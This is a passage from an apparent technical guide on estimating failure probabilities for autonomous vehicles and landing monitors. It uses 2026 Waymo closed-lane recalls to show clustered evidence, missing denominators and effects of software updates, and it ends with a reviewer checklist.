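In 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, although such closures are normal and any developer would list them as a condition to handle.

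Waymo described the early events in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone on a freeway, and five more such events followed on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began installing new software on 16 June. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

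The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways the next day. It called the operations "an imminent hazard" and said the incursions had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

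Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so a crash rate would not reveal the problem. An estimate of p based on crashes would even have fallen, since each of these trips added miles without a crash.

According to the July filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These two causes belong to different terms of the inequality. A car that doesn't recognise a closure treats an unusual scene as an ordinary road, which resembles a missed unfamiliar input. If it recognises the closure but enters to avoid something else, it has ranked the dangers wrongly, and a better detector wouldn't help. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, which concerned flooded roads. The cars could detect a lane that might be impassable, but on faster roads they might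 slow down without stopping. This is a failure of the response, so it belongs in r.

The events were also clustered. Of the 13 that Waymo dated in April and May, 12 happened on two days. Cars running the same software will probably make the same mistake at the same set of cones, so a hundred cars' safe trips past one well-marked closure are much weaker evidence than one car's safe trips past a hundred different closures. An analyst who treats each trip as an independent trial will therefore overstate how much a clean record proves.

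The counts also don't give a failure rate. The July filing lists the closures that cars entered, but not how many they handled correctly. Thirteen failures would be more alarming in 100 closures than in a million. Without the total, it is also hard to judge a repair, since a month with few or no failures may mean that the software works or that the cars met few closures.

The landing estimate has a similar error if reviewers counted unfamiliar landings only among those the monitor flagged. If the monitor misses 90% of unfamiliar landings, u is 0.01 instead of the reported 0.001, and the total is 9.0 × 10⁻³, about 145 times the stated estimate.

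To expose this error, the developer needs a record of unusual scenes from a source other than the vehicle. The highway authority knows where and when closures are planned, so the developer can match them with each car's route and check every pass, including those where the software detected nothing unusual. If 3,000 passes at varied closures include no incursion, the failure probability is at most 0.1% per closure with 95% confidence. Police dispatch records could serve the same purpose for roadblocks. Some changes can't appear in any scene, such as the low tyre grip that the racing car's confidence score couldn't detect. To find those, the developer has to compare the vehicle's predicted movement with its actual movement.

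### Changes after approval

Every input to the estimate describes a system at a particular time, but developers later update the software, parts wear out, and new components change where the vehicle goes.

An estimate can be too low because the analyst assumed that a repair worked. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because some of its cars had stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the bus turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers vehicles that had already received the corrected software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report. An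 analyst who removed the earlier violations from the failure count when the fix went out would have underestimated the failure probability.

An update can also affect behavior it wasn't meant to change. Waymo's June software gave construction zones a higher priority relative to other freeway hazards. That was sensible, but it means tests of how earlier software handled those other hazards no longer fully apply.

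In the landing example, suppose the 3 million simulated approaches were spread evenly over 30 software releases. Only 100,000 of them tested the current release, so the upper bound on p from those tests alone is 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the total rises to 9.1 × 10⁻⁵. Retraining the network also changes its internal numbers, which can invalidate a monitor whose limits were set using the old network. The developer then has to measure a and m again, even if the monitor's code hasn't changed.

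Repeating an assessment after a change doesn't help if the assessment method is flawed. After revising MCAS in March 2016, Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazards again in a simulator, but the severity rating stayed the same.

Sensors age more slowly. Suppose a camera lens becomes hazy over three years, and the monitor's miss rate rises by one percentage point a month, from 5% to 41%. The failure estimate should rise from 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly seven times higher. The share of landings flagged hardly moves, because most flags are false alarms:

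(1 − u)·a + u·(1 − m) falls from 1.09% to 1.06%.

In a fleet with 10,000 landings a month, that is 106 flags instead of 109, but the monthly count varies by about ten in either direction by chance. A monitor that keeps adjusting to recent images could hide even this small change, because each month's images look much like the last month's.

Replaying old recordings won't reveal the haze, since they came from a clean lens. The developer has to point aged cameras at something with a known appearance, such as a test pattern in the hangar, or fly an old and a new camera over the same runways and compare the results. Old recordings are useful for checking a software update because only the software changes. The developer can keep a fixed set of unfamiliar landings, never train on it, and measure m on it after every release. The developer still needs a separate sample of recent landings to catch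 conditions that the fixed set lacks.

A safety filter can change the controller's inputs even without any fault or wear, because replacing actions sends the vehicle into states that the original controller seldom visited. This may have happened in the overtaking study when filters switched too early. A landing monitor can have the same effect, since each false alarm leads to a second approach, perhaps with less fuel and in fading light. If all 3 million simulated approaches were first attempts, they provide no evidence about second ones, which follow about 1% of landings in the example. A developer can find the problem by running the complete system with the filter on, recording the states it reaches, and checking how many lie outside the tested range.

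### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can take these questions in order. An unsatisfactory answer to an early one may make the later ones pointless.

1. What exactly counts as a failure, and per what unit? If the definition covers only crashes, ask how many times the vehicle entered a place it should have stayed out of, and whether the count includes harm caused by the fallback.
2. Which software release, sensors and operating area does each input describe? Any input measured on an earlier version needs new evidence or a reason why the change couldn't have affected it.
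3. How many independent cases lie behind each number? A thousand trips past one closure, or a thousand landings by one aircraft, may be close to a single case.
4. Did the tests draw conditions in the proportions expected in service? If not, ask for the failure rate in the worst condition.
5. Who decided which landings were unfamiliar, and did they look at landings without a flag? If they reviewed only flagged ones, the value of u is a lower limit.
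6. Which unfamiliar inputs produced the miss rate? For anything outside that list, set m to 1 and ask what evidence limits how often it occurs.
7. Does the estimate multiply two probabilities? Ask for a count of how often both events happened together. If there isn't one, replace the product with the smaller of the two.
8. Is any value of g below 1? Ask how many missed unfamiliar landings support it, and restore the 1 if the answer is none.
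9. Did the fallback tests start from states in which the monitor had raised a flag, with the original cause still present? If people are part of the fallback, ask whether they faced every alarm that the cause would set off.
10. Which premises have no measurement behind them, including those that fixed the severity rating? Recalculate the total with each one false, and ask for evidence on the premises that change it most.
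11. What confidence applies to the total, after allowing for every input that could be wrong?
12. If the true failure probability were ten times the estimate, which measurement in service would show it, and how soon? In the landing example, the true rate would be about one failure in 1,600 landings. A fleet with 10,000 landings a month would see about six failures a month, so its operator would soon notice. An operator with 20 landings a month could wait more than six years for the first.
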